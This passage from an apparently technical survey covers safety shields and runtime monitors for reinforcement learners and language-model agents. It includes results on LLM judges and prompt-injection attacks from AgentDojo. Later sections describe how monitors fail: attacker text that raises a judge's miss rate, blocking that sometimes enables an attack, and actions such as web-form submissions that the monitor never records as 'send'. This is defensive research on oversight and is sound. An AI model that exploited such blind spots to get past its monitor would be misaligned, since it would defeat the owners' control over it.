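A shield that intervenes as late as possible can also make a learner perform badly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the substitute action may be safe but far from the best one for the task, and that the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region. The car in the second table shows a mild form of this. It accelerates to speed 3 and then has to brake hard, whereas a driver who knew the limit in advance would have approached more evenly.

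### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield comes after the learner and replaces its chosen action if that action is unsafe. At d = 5 and v = 2, a preemptive shield would offer "brake" and "keep speed". If the learner chose to accelerate, a post-posed shield would execute one of those two actions instead.

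Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region, so the soundness proof covers both. As *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) points out, a post-posed shield only needs to take one action from the preemptive shield's list, preferably the learner's own choice if the list includes it. The two shields differ in what they require of the learner and in what the learner learns from them.

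A preemptive shield in effect gives the learner a different Markov decision process, one without the unsafe actions, so the learning algorithm must handle a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. A post-posed shield does not require this. The learner needs no information about the shield, which can even protect an already trained system with a fixed strategy.

But if the learner proposes one action and the environment executes another, it is unclear which should get credit for the reward. The learner can use the reward to update its estimate for the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for the proposed action.

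- The learner records a punishment. It then learns to avoid the action without ever having violated the policy, though nothing guarantees that its final strategy is free of unsafe actions.
- The learner records the reward that the executed action earned. It may then go on proposing unsafe actions forever, which is harmless while the shield replaces them.

Under both options, the shield has to stay on after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates future rewards, learn from the executed action as well as the unsafe proposal. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests an "informed" shield, which sends a negative reward for each action blocked in a state as soon as the learner enters that state, so the learner gets information about actions it has not carried out.

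The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only if all of them are unsafe. This leaves more of the decision to the learner and lets it update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

Many learning algorithms are proven to converge to an optimal strategy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under two conditions, these proofs still hold with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. The algorithm then converges to the best strategy that the shield permits.

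- The learner must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank example, it needs to know how long the valve has been open, since this determines which actions the shield will allow. The condition is unnecessary if the current observation already determines the shield's state, as it does for the car.
- If a post-posed shield has to choose an action itself, it must do so with probabilities that do not change over time. Otherwise the learner would face an environment whose rules keep changing.

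In experiments, preemptive shields tend to work better during training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), whose examples include a bouncing ball and a car's cruise control, learners with preemptive shields converged faster and outperformed those with post-posed shields. The learners with preemptive shields also found simpler strategies, because they never explored the unsafe part of the state space.

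*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested using a shield only at first. One version switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, and another applied it less and less often. The learner whose shield was removed gradually performed about as well as one that kept its shield. However, the guarantee ends as soon as the shield may let an unsafe proposal through.

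### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in 2017 and 2018 on problems that are small by present standards. The times in the table are for computing the shield on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | Policy | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Only unshielded learners received negative rewards |
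| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Do not hit walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | Only one shielded version found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | Do not hit walls | 2 s | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, the shielded car never did |
| Hot-water tank | As above | under 1 s | Both learners found the best strategy, the shielded one much sooner |
| Maze with a ghost, similar to Pac-Man | Do not touch the ghost | under 7 s | The shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode |

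They also used a shield in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The policy required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shielded learner scored about as well as the unshielded one and never violated the policy.

In the smaller grid, an unshielded learner that received a large penalty for each violation did not reach the maximum reward, while the shielded learner and the unshielded one with ordinary penalties did. The large penalty was a poor substitute for a shield because it made the learner worse at its task and still let it violate the policy while learning. In the larger grid, penalties also hurt shielded learners. The shielded learner that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected.

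These experiments provide more evidence about the effect of shields on learning than about the guarantee, because the designers had made sure that the guarantee's assumptions held. In both grids, the abstraction matched the environment exactly. In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A robot's shield would have to get such facts from its sensors.

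### The size of the game

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of its states and transitions, and the number of states can be enormous. If the car's distance and speed are whole numbers, with distance from 0 to 1,000 and speed from 0 to 50, there are 51,051 states. Two such cars approaching the same crossing have about 2.6 billion joint states, and each further car multiplies that number by 51,051.

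A good abstraction leaves out everything that the policy does not depend on. The Seaquest screen can show more images than any program could list, but the shield needs only three quantities. Alshiekh and colleagues could therefore compute shields for learners whose state spaces were much larger than the abstraction's.

The policy can also make the game too large. Bloem and colleagues computed shields for combinations of rules from the specification of a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection. They used a laptop and limited each attempt to an hour.

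| Rules combined | States of the policy automaton | Output signals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 242 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | over 3,600 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | over 3,600 s |

Two of the automata have 12 states, but one shield took a tenth of a second to compute and the other was not finished after an hour. The second circuit has more than twice as many output signals, and each additional signal doubles the number of possible outputs.

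Much of this cost comes from trying to interfere as little as possible. After an error, the shield cannot determine the design's intended behavior, so it tracks the set of all states that behavior might have led to. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the policy automaton. Shields for learners avoid this step because they continue from the state that the executed action leads to.

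The same growth occurs if the shield cannot observe the full state. Suppose the car's sensor can be off by 1 in either direction and reports d = 5. The distance may be 4, 5 or 6, so the shield may allow an action only if it is safe for all three. In general, the shield must track the set of states that fit everything observed so far, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by splitting the model into submodels and computing their shields in parallel. The submodels exchange information about the states and actions where they meet. In experiments with deep reinforcement learning, this made the computation more efficient and preserved the shield's properties.

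Pranger and Könighofer's overview of recent extensions describes two other ways to save effort. When there are several agents, designers can compute a separate shield for each, based on assumptions about the other agents that their shields must guarantee. Designers can also analyse a trained neural network and then activate the shield only in the parts of the state space where the network proved unsafe.

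### Continuous states and policies about numbers

A real car's distance and speed vary continuously, so its game has infinitely many states. One solution is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a single state. The abstraction must then allow for every point in the cell. For example, a car that is between 5 and 6 metres from the wall and moves 2.5 metres towards it ends up between 2.5 and 3.5 metres away. This range overlaps two cells, and the shield must allow for the car being in the one nearer the wall. This imprecision accumulates from step to step and makes the shield more cautious. Smaller cells reduce it, but in a system with n variables, halving the cell width along each one multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ.

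*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends temporal logic so that policies can include direct comparisons between numbers. In the paper's running example, the environment supplies a number x at each step and the system responds with a number y, subject to two rules.

- If x is below 10, then y must be above 9 at the next step.
- If x is at least 10, then y must be at most x at the same step.

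Although x and y can take infinitely many values, the rules depend on only three comparisons: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. Rodríguez and colleagues replace each comparison with a variable that is true or false, then add a formula that records which combinations are possible. For instance, if x is 5, y cannot be both above 9 and at most x. The result is an ordinary temporal logic policy, which existing programs can solve as a finite game.

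At run time, the shield translates the numbers into truth values and checks them against the winning region. If the combination is not allowed, a solver finds a number that produces an allowed combination. Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is 10 now, and the learner proposes y = 11. The first rule requires y to be above 9, and the second requires it to be at most 10. If y must be a whole number, only 10 satisfies both rules, so the shield replaces 11 with 10.

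Often several corrections are possible, and Rodríguez and colleagues show how to pick the one closest to the learner's proposal. A closest safe value always exists for whole numbers but not for real numbers. If y must be below 10 and the learner proposes 11, then 9.9 is closer than 9, 9.99 is closer still, and so on without end. The shield can still get within any tolerance of 10 that the designer sets.

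The method comes in two versions, both proved sound. One uses the whole winning region. The other uses a single winning strategy, which fixes the truth value of each comparison at each step and leaves the learner to choose numbers that fit. The second version is usually faster to compute, but it corrects more outputs than necessary, because it also changes safe outputs whose truth values differ from the strategy's. With ordinary true-or-false outputs, this version would be pointless because the shield would determine every action.

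Each comparison in such a policy relates numbers from the same step, so the policy cannot express that the next distance equals the current distance minus the speed. For the braking car, a designer would still have to work out the limit d ≥ w(w + 1)/2 separately and write it into the policy.

### Where the model comes from

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of the environment. They consider this unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, a shield cannot identify safe actions without a model.

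Pranger and Könighofer (2026) observe that shields are widely studied but seldom used in reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons. Building a model requires knowing specialized modelling languages, which few people who train learners do. There was also little software to connect programs that compute shields with programs that train learners. Their own tool, Tempest, produced a table of allowed actions that users had to parse and integrate themselves.

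Their Python library, TempestPy, removes this second obstacle. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then wraps the training environment in a preemptive or post-posed shield. The user can replace chance events in the model with an opponent's moves, which gives a worst-case guarantee, as in a safety game. The tool also generates the model automatically for MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds.

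For other environments, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The soundness proof relies on both. If the function rounds a distance up instead of down, it has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

Designers who lack a model of the environment can still build a shield, but its guarantee will be weaker. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, the shield infers a model while the learner trains. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes the safe region from data.

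## Guarantees that hold only with a probability

The exact shields of the previous section rule out every violation as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. No shield can do that if even the safest action sometimes ends in a violation, or if nobody knows which outcomes are likely. The policy can also introduce uncertainty. If it forbids emails that contain personal data, a classifier has to decide whether an email contains any, and it will sometimes be wrong. In both situations, the guarantee can only limit the probability of a violating trace.

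### How risk accumulates

Suppose each step of a run violates the policy with probability e, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one violation in H steps is then

1 − (1 − e)^H.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Without independence, the risk of the whole run can differ a lot from this formula. With e = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the risk is 0.1% if the same 0.1% of runs violate the policy at every step, and 100% if every run contains exactly one violation. But it never exceeds H × e, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This *union bound* means that a designer can keep the risk of a run below δ by keeping the risk of each step below δ/H. In a run without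 a set end, no fixed risk per step is small enough, so the limits have to shrink from step to step.

### A threshold for single actions

Suppose the car that brakes before a wall has a 1% chance of failing at each attempt to brake, and that a failure leaves its speed unchanged. An exact shield must allow for the brakes failing every time. Any moving car could then hit the wall, so the winning region contains only the states in which the car stands still, and the shield never lets it start. If the car did start from d = 10 and tried to brake at every step, it would crash only after ten failures in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

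Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. For each action a in the present state, it uses the probability val(a) of a later violation if the learner takes a and makes the safest possible choices from then on. Let optval be the smallest of these values. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

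where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, the learner may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. The safest action always passes, so the learner never runs out of actions, as it could under a fixed limit in a state where everything is dangerous. The rule does not help the parked car, though. Standing still carries no risk, so optval is 0 and the shield blocks every action with any risk at all.

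This threshold does not bound the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample, which can be illustrated with a robot that passes two crossings and then a bridge. At each crossing, the robot can wait, which is safe, or drive straight on, which causes an accident with probability 10%. The bridge causes an accident with probability 10% whatever the robot does.

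| Robot's choices | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Waits at both crossings | 10% |
| Drives on at one crossing | 19% |
| Drives on at both crossings | 27.1% |

At each crossing, val is 19% for driving on and 10% for waiting. A shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows the robot to drive on at both crossings, as does a shield with a fixed limit of 20% per action, although the total risk is then 27.1%. With 20 crossings instead of two, val would still be 19% at each of them, and a robot that never waited would have an accident with probability 89%. Here val understates the risk because it is calculated as if all later choices were safe, but nothing forces the learner to choose safely.

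Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may violate the policy with high probability. Their shield guarantees only that after each allowed action there is some way to continue with a risk of at most optval/δ. The TempestPy library of Pranger and Könighofer still uses a variant of this rule, which compares each action's risk with a fixed threshold, again assuming the safest choices afterwards. In the library's sample code, the threshold is 5% and the risk covers the next 15 steps.

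Such shields can still help a learner a great deal. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on Pac-Man, using a ten-step horizon and a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. Leaving the dots out of the model reduced the number of states in one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². The table gives results for the 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
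|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

A game ends when Pac-Man clears the maze or a ghost catches him. Even with the shield, ghosts caught him in 16% of games with one ghost and in every game with four. The shield looks ten steps ahead, which is not enough to keep him from being encircled. In a second experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit.

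### Limiting the risk of the whole run

Heck and colleagues instead limit the probability of reaching a bad state over the whole run. Their shields use the run's history, the present state, and the probabilities with which the learner chooses between actions. A shield is *safe* if the shielded run reaches a bad state with probability at most ν, whatever strategy the learner follows. It is *maximally permissive* if it leaves unchanged every strategy that already meets this limit. These properties correspond to soundness and transparency, but apply to strategies rather than traces.

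For ν = 0, a shield that allows only the safest actions has both properties. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, Theorem 3 describes an environment with five states in which no shield has both. For example, with ν = 0.5, a coin toss sends the learner to room A or room B, and each room offers one harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation.

- A learner that takes the bad action only in room A has a risk of 50%, so a maximally permissive shield must let it.
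- A learner that takes the bad action only in room B also has a risk of 50%, so the shield must let it too.
- A learner that takes the bad action in both rooms has a risk of 100%. In either room, the shield observes exactly what it would observe with one of the other two learners, so it lets the action through.

As with Schneider's information flow policies, whether the learner complies depends on what it would have done in the other room, which the shield cannot observe.

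A designer therefore has to give something up. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the learner behaves as safely as possible on all the paths it did not take. It adds up the extra risk the learner has taken so far, weighting each addition by the probability of reaching that point, and permits only the safest actions once the sum would otherwise exceed the limit. In the robot example, the limit is 20% and the bridge accounts for 10 percentage points, which leaves 10 for the crossings. Driving on at the first crossing adds 9 points. Doing so again would add another 8.1, so the shield makes the robot wait. This keeps the total risk below the limit on a single road. In the two-room example, the total risk can exceed the limit because the shield permits the bad action in each room. The optimistic shield is maximally permissive, but it guarantees only that, at any moment, the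 actions it has let through are compatible with some strategy that meets the limit.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other paths and is safe. For the robot, the worst possible risk is 27.1%, and the shield permits nothing risky until this has fallen by 7.1 points. Waiting at the first crossing lowers it to 19%, after which the robot may take any action. But in the two rooms, the shield never permits the bad action, even though permitting it in one room would be safe.

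The *saturated* shields lie between these two. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further strategy. One saturated shield permits the bad action in room A but never in room B, and another does the reverse. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. They have no algorithm that produces one directly, so they approach it step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and choices. For each entry, they calculate the worst risk that any learner could reach if the shield also permitted this choice, and they add the choice if that risk is at most ν. Every shield along the way is safe. The result depends on the order of the log, since permitting one choice early may raise the risk so much that adding a more useful one later would push it above ν.

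The log can also grow during training, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would allow the bad action in whichever room the learner entered, and the risk would again be 100%.

The experiments covered four tasks, three kinds of learner and three limits. The table shows results under the 20% limit for a "greedy" learner, which ignores safety. The single-step shield is a version of Jansen and colleagues' rule that compares risks by their difference rather than their ratio.

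| Task | Risk without shield | Single-step shield: risk, actions allowed | Only safest actions: actions allowed | Shield built from a log: risk, actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 12.5%, 74% | 2% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 47.9%, 100% | 77% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 24.0%, 100% | 21% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 13.9%, 92% | 16% | 20.0%, 74% |

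The single-step shield blocked nothing in two of the four tasks and exceeded the limit in both. In the power management task, it left the risk at 47.9% even with a limit of 1%, while the shield built from a log kept the risk at 1.0% and allowed 79% of actions. In the large drone task, the single-step shield stayed within the limit and blocked less than the safe shield, though nothing in its construction ensured this.

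A safe shield guarantees that each episode contains a violation with probability at most ν, whatever the learner does. This is weaker than guaranteeing that no trace violates the policy. If ν is 1%, about 100 of 10,000 training episodes may still contain a violation. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

### Robust shields for unknown probabilities

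Designers rarely know these probabilities, but they can estimate them from samples. A shield that treats the estimates as exact may permit an action whose true risk is above the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) therefore uses a set of possible values for each probability. Its shield must keep the risk below a limit p even if an adversary picks the worst values from these sets and can change them at every step.

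The shield carries a *violation budget* through the run, which starts at p. Let y be the present budget. Together with its action, the learner proposes a budget v(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

- for the worst probabilities in the set, the average of v(s′) is at most y, and
- each v(s′) is at least the smallest risk that the learner can achieve from s′ in the worst case.

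For example, suppose the budget is 5% and an action leads to a dangerous state with a probability between 5% and 15%. From that state, even the safest strategy has a risk of 30%. Otherwise, the learner reaches a harmless state, from which it can avoid all risk. The action needs a budget of at most 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%, so the shield permits it. The learner can assign the remaining 0.5% to the harmless state, where it may then take a risk of about 0.5% / 0.85 ≈ 0.6%. If there were fewer samples and the interval extended to 20%, the action would need 6% and the shield would block it.

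By Theorem 1, the learner always has an acceptable proposal and the risk of the run never exceeds p. The bound holds because a state in which the policy has been violated has a budget of 1, and the average budget never rises from one step to the next. So after any number of steps, the probability of a violation is at most the initial budget.

Theorem 2 also shows that the shield barely reduces the reward the learner can achieve. For every strategy that meets the limit, some acceptable strategy earns nearly the same reward, and exactly the same if the designer has computed the smallest achievable risks exactly. The theorem requires that the smallest risk at the start be strictly below p and, if the shield uses an abstraction, that the abstract history determine the real one. It is consistent with the result about the two rooms because here the learner has to divide its budget before the coin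 toss, for instance 100% for room A and 0% for room B. This division gives the shield the missing information about what the learner would do in the other room.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain the sets by sampling each action in each state many times and computing a confidence interval for the probability of every outcome. The intervals shrink slowly. Suppose an environment has 100 possible transitions, and all the intervals must be correct at once with 95% confidence. An outcome that never occurred in 10 samples may still have a probability of up to 56%. The limit falls to 0.8% after 1,000 samples and 0.04% after 20,000. The limit never reaches zero, so samples alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. The designer must know in advance either which outcomes are possible or a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

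The resulting guarantee, Theorem 3, involves two probabilities. With, say, 95% confidence, the samples produce a shield under which every run has a risk of violation of at most p. Otherwise the shield may be wrong, and if it is, it is wrong in every run that uses it. The guarantee applies only after the sampling, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

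The experiments compared four shields in two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields based on simple estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples, though their learners tended to earn more reward. In one Pac-Man variant, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. With more samples, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built with the true probabilities. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, too few to detect a small excess over the limit.

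### RECREG

The learner's proposals become complicated when each action has many possible outcomes, because every outcome needs its own budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler check. The learner trains one strategy for the task and a backup strategy only for avoiding violations. At step t, the shield calculates the risk of a violation if the learner takes the proposed action and follows the backup from then on. The shield allows the action if this risk is below a threshold εₜ, and otherwise uses the backup's action.

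The thresholds must add up to at most ε. For an episode of T steps, each can be ε/T. For an endless run, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to ε over all steps. They state in Theorem 1 that the run then violates the policy with probability at most ε, if the backup's own risk at the start is below ε.

The published proof has a gap. It adds up the thresholds but leaves out the risk that the backup takes when it acts before the last task action. Suppose ε is 5%, an episode has ten steps and each threshold is 0.5%. Let the first step carry an unavoidable risk of 4%, and let the task strategy propose an action with an immediate risk of 0.49% at each of the other nine, with no further risk afterwards. All the conditions of the theorem hold. The backup acts first, the shield permits the nine task actions, and the total risk is

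1 − 0.96 × 0.9951⁹ ≈ 8.2%.

A weaker bound does hold. A backup action leaves the backup's average remaining risk unchanged, and a permitted task action raises it by less than εₜ. The risk of the run is therefore at most the backup's initial risk plus the sum of the thresholds, and this total is less than 2ε. If the backup has no risk at the start, the bound is ε, as in the theorem.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risks. In the exact mode it knows all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies from the first episode. In the model-based mode it estimates them from experience. It also assumes that any action with too high a risk shows this within a fixed number of steps H*. The guarantee then begins once the learner has tried every action in every state on the order of

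(H*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|S||A|/δ)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is a margin smaller than the step's threshold and δ limits the chance of a wrong estimate. With H* = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.01, this comes to about a billion tries for each pair, leaving constant factors aside. Some of them are tries of dangerous actions, made before the guarantee applies. The model-free mode learns the risks directly, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

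In practice, equal thresholds of ε/T make the shield too restrictive. Goodall and Belardinelli instead keep a running budget, from which they subtract the immediate risk of each step. The resulting thresholds usually add up to more than ε, so Theorem 1 does not cover them.

They compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides a budget among the next states and also needs the true probabilities.

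| Task | Required share of safe runs | RECREG: safe runs, reward | ProbShield: safe runs, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
| Grid with coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required level once, and Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to measurement error. They also combined RECREG with a neural network that predicts what happens next from screen images. In the Atari game Seaquest, this version scored higher than the other methods and rarely violated the policy. It uses the network's predictions to judge whether an action is safe, so a guarantee would require a bound on the error in those predictions.

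### When a classifier applies the policy

For some policies the environment poses no problem, but violations are hard to recognize. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but deciding whether the text contains personal data takes judgement. Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that such judgements are correct. The later theorems instead use a *judge*, such as a language model, that scores each proposed action, and the monitor blocks the action if the score is too high.

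The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* lets a violation through, and a *false block* stops a compliant action. Suppose a judge gives one of three scores, with these frequencies.

| Score | Among violating actions | Among compliant actions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 5% |
| Medium | 9% | 25% |
| Low | 1% | 70% |

The owner can then choose between rules such as the following.

| What the monitor blocks | Misses | False blocks |
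|---|---|---|
| High scores | 10% | 5% |
| High scores, and medium scores five times in nine | 5% | 19% |
| High and medium scores | 1% | 30% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

Theorem 2 states that rules of this kind, which block the scores most typical of violations first and decide at random at the borderline score, are the best possible using the same scores. With this judge, keeping misses to at most 5% therefore means accepting at least 19% false blocks. A judge with more information, such as where an instruction came from, may do better.

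These rates apply to a single decision, and misses accumulate over a run. If one proposal in ten is a violation and the judge misses 1% of violations, each proposal has a 0.1% chance of being a missed violation. Over 1,000 independent proposals, the chance of at least one missed violation is 63%.

Only the last rule in the table can guarantee that no trace violates the policy, because some violations receive even the low score. An owner who needs that guarantee can replace the policy with a stricter one that a program can check exactly, such as "no emails to anyone outside the approved list", though this also blocks harmless messages.

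### Calibration

The owner usually doesn't know a judge's error rates and has to estimate them from examples. Ray uses *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that works for any judge and any distribution of scores. The owner collects examples of violations, has the judge score them and sets the threshold so that misses among them are rare enough. By Theorem 4, if the target probability of missing a single violation is δ/H, the probability that a violation gets through in an episode of H steps is at most δ. The theorem requires later violations to resemble the examples, in the sense that swapping them wouldn't change the statistics. The bound is also an average over all the sets of examples the owner might have collected, so the probability may be higher for a particular threshold.

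The method counts one extra miss as a precaution, so with n examples it can never certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). A target of 5% over 100 steps means a miss rate of 0.05% per violation, which takes at least 1,999 examples to certify. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the target blocks everything. An owner who has recordings of whole episodes can calibrate on those and avoid the division by H.

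Ray tested 23 judges on 132 written instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate tasks and 35 the goals of attackers. Each calibration used half of the examples. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations per decision, every judge blocked everything. This was due more to the number of examples than to the quality of the judges, since 17 or 18 violations are too few to certify a miss rate below about 5.3%. With a 10% target, a judge based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so it may not have met the target. The judges scored short instructions without context, so these rates are weak evidence about how they would perform on real tool calls.

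An attacker who influences the text that the judge reads can break the assumption that later violations resemble the examples. By Theorem 5, if the attacker raises the miss rate by at most η, the limit for an episode rises from δ to δ + Hη. With 100 steps, an η of 1% makes the limit meaningless. The owner can compensate by calibrating to δ/H − η, but needs a proven upper limit for η that is smaller than δ/H. In Ray's test, one fixed change to what the judges read raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Such a test gives only a lower limit for η.

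### Testing with the monitor switched on

Knowing a judge's errors exactly is not enough to predict how an agent behaves once the monitor can block it. Ray's Proposition 2 concerns two agents that act identically without a monitor and whose actions get the same scores. When the monitor blocks a violation, the first agent stops, so one intervention keeps it safe. The second agent proposes another violation, so keeping it safe takes two interventions. No analysis of runs without the monitor can distinguish these agents.

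If the owner has a complete finite model of how an agent reacts to being blocked, linear programming can find the best monitor for any level of risk (Ray's Theorem 3). In a small model of an agent that tries again after a block, with risk limited to 5%, the best monitor that remembered the whole run had a cost of 0.55. The cost was 0.86 for the best monitor that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for the best monitor with a fixed threshold. Nobody has such a model for real agents, so the owner has to run them with the monitor in place.

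Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model as the agent and two judges, using each judge for 949 episodes that contained an attack.

| | No monitor | Judge with 7 billion parameters | Judge with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter monitor stopped most of the attacks, but it blocked more than three quarters of all calls and reduced completed tasks by almost a third. The fall from 45 to 30 with the milder monitor could be due to chance.

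Ray also compared each of 389 episodes with and without a monitor. For the stricter monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the milder one, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking can even enable an attack, although some of these cases might come from random differences between two runs of the same agent.

The figure of 4 successful attacks in 949 episodes is a measured frequency, not a proved bound. The measured rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 1.1%, for one agent and one collection of attacks. At that rate, the probability that at least one attack succeeds in 1,000 such episodes is about 98%.

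## Does the monitor see every action that matters?

The proofs so far cover sequences of symbols such as "read" and "send". The guarantee extends to the files, messages and money that owners care about only if the symbols represent them correctly. Schneider warned that his rule against sending after a file read has its intended meaning only if every way of sending a message counts as "send" and every way of reading a file as "read". A program may have many ways to send messages, some of them hard to find, and whoever writes the policy has to identify them all.

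### From events to symbols

Let Ω be the set of all courses of events that can occur in an installation. For a course of events w, let h(w) be the trace of symbols that the monitor records for the actions it lets through. The owner's real requirement is a set W ⊆ Ω of acceptable courses of events. A sound monitor guarantees that h(w) ∈ P. To conclude that w ∈ W, the owner also needs the condition

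for every w ∈ Ω, if h(w) ∈ P then w ∈ W.

If the condition fails, some sequence of events violates the owner's requirement even though its symbols comply with the policy. A transparent monitor must allow that sequence.

Suppose a program can read private files, send emails and submit web forms. The owner wants nothing to leave the computer after the program reads a private file, but the monitor has symbols only for reads and emails.

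| What happens (w) | What the monitor records (h(w)) | Does h(w) comply with P? | Is w acceptable to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| email, read | send, read | yes | yes |
| read, email | read, send | no | no |
| read, web form | read | yes | no |

The last row violates the condition. The proof of soundness is still correct, since no trace of symbols contains "send" after "read". The owner can repair the gap in three ways:

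- map web forms to "send", so that the monitor blocks the form,
- run the program where it cannot submit web forms, which removes the last row from Ω, or
- settle for the weaker requirement that no email follows a read.

An owner who is unsure about an operation might map it to "send" to be careful. At worst, the monitor then blocks some harmless actions. Mapping uncertain operations to a symbol that permits further actions is riskier. In the shop from earlier sections, the agent may open an order once it has identified the customer. If h also maps failed identity checks to "identify", the agent can open orders for customers it never identified.

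### Events that look the same to the monitor

Sometimes no choice of P is good enough, because h maps an acceptable course of events and an unacceptable one to the same symbols. Suppose the monitor receives an email's recipient and size but not its text. An order to a supplier may then look the same as an email that leaks a customer's address to that supplier, so the monitor must allow both or refuse both.

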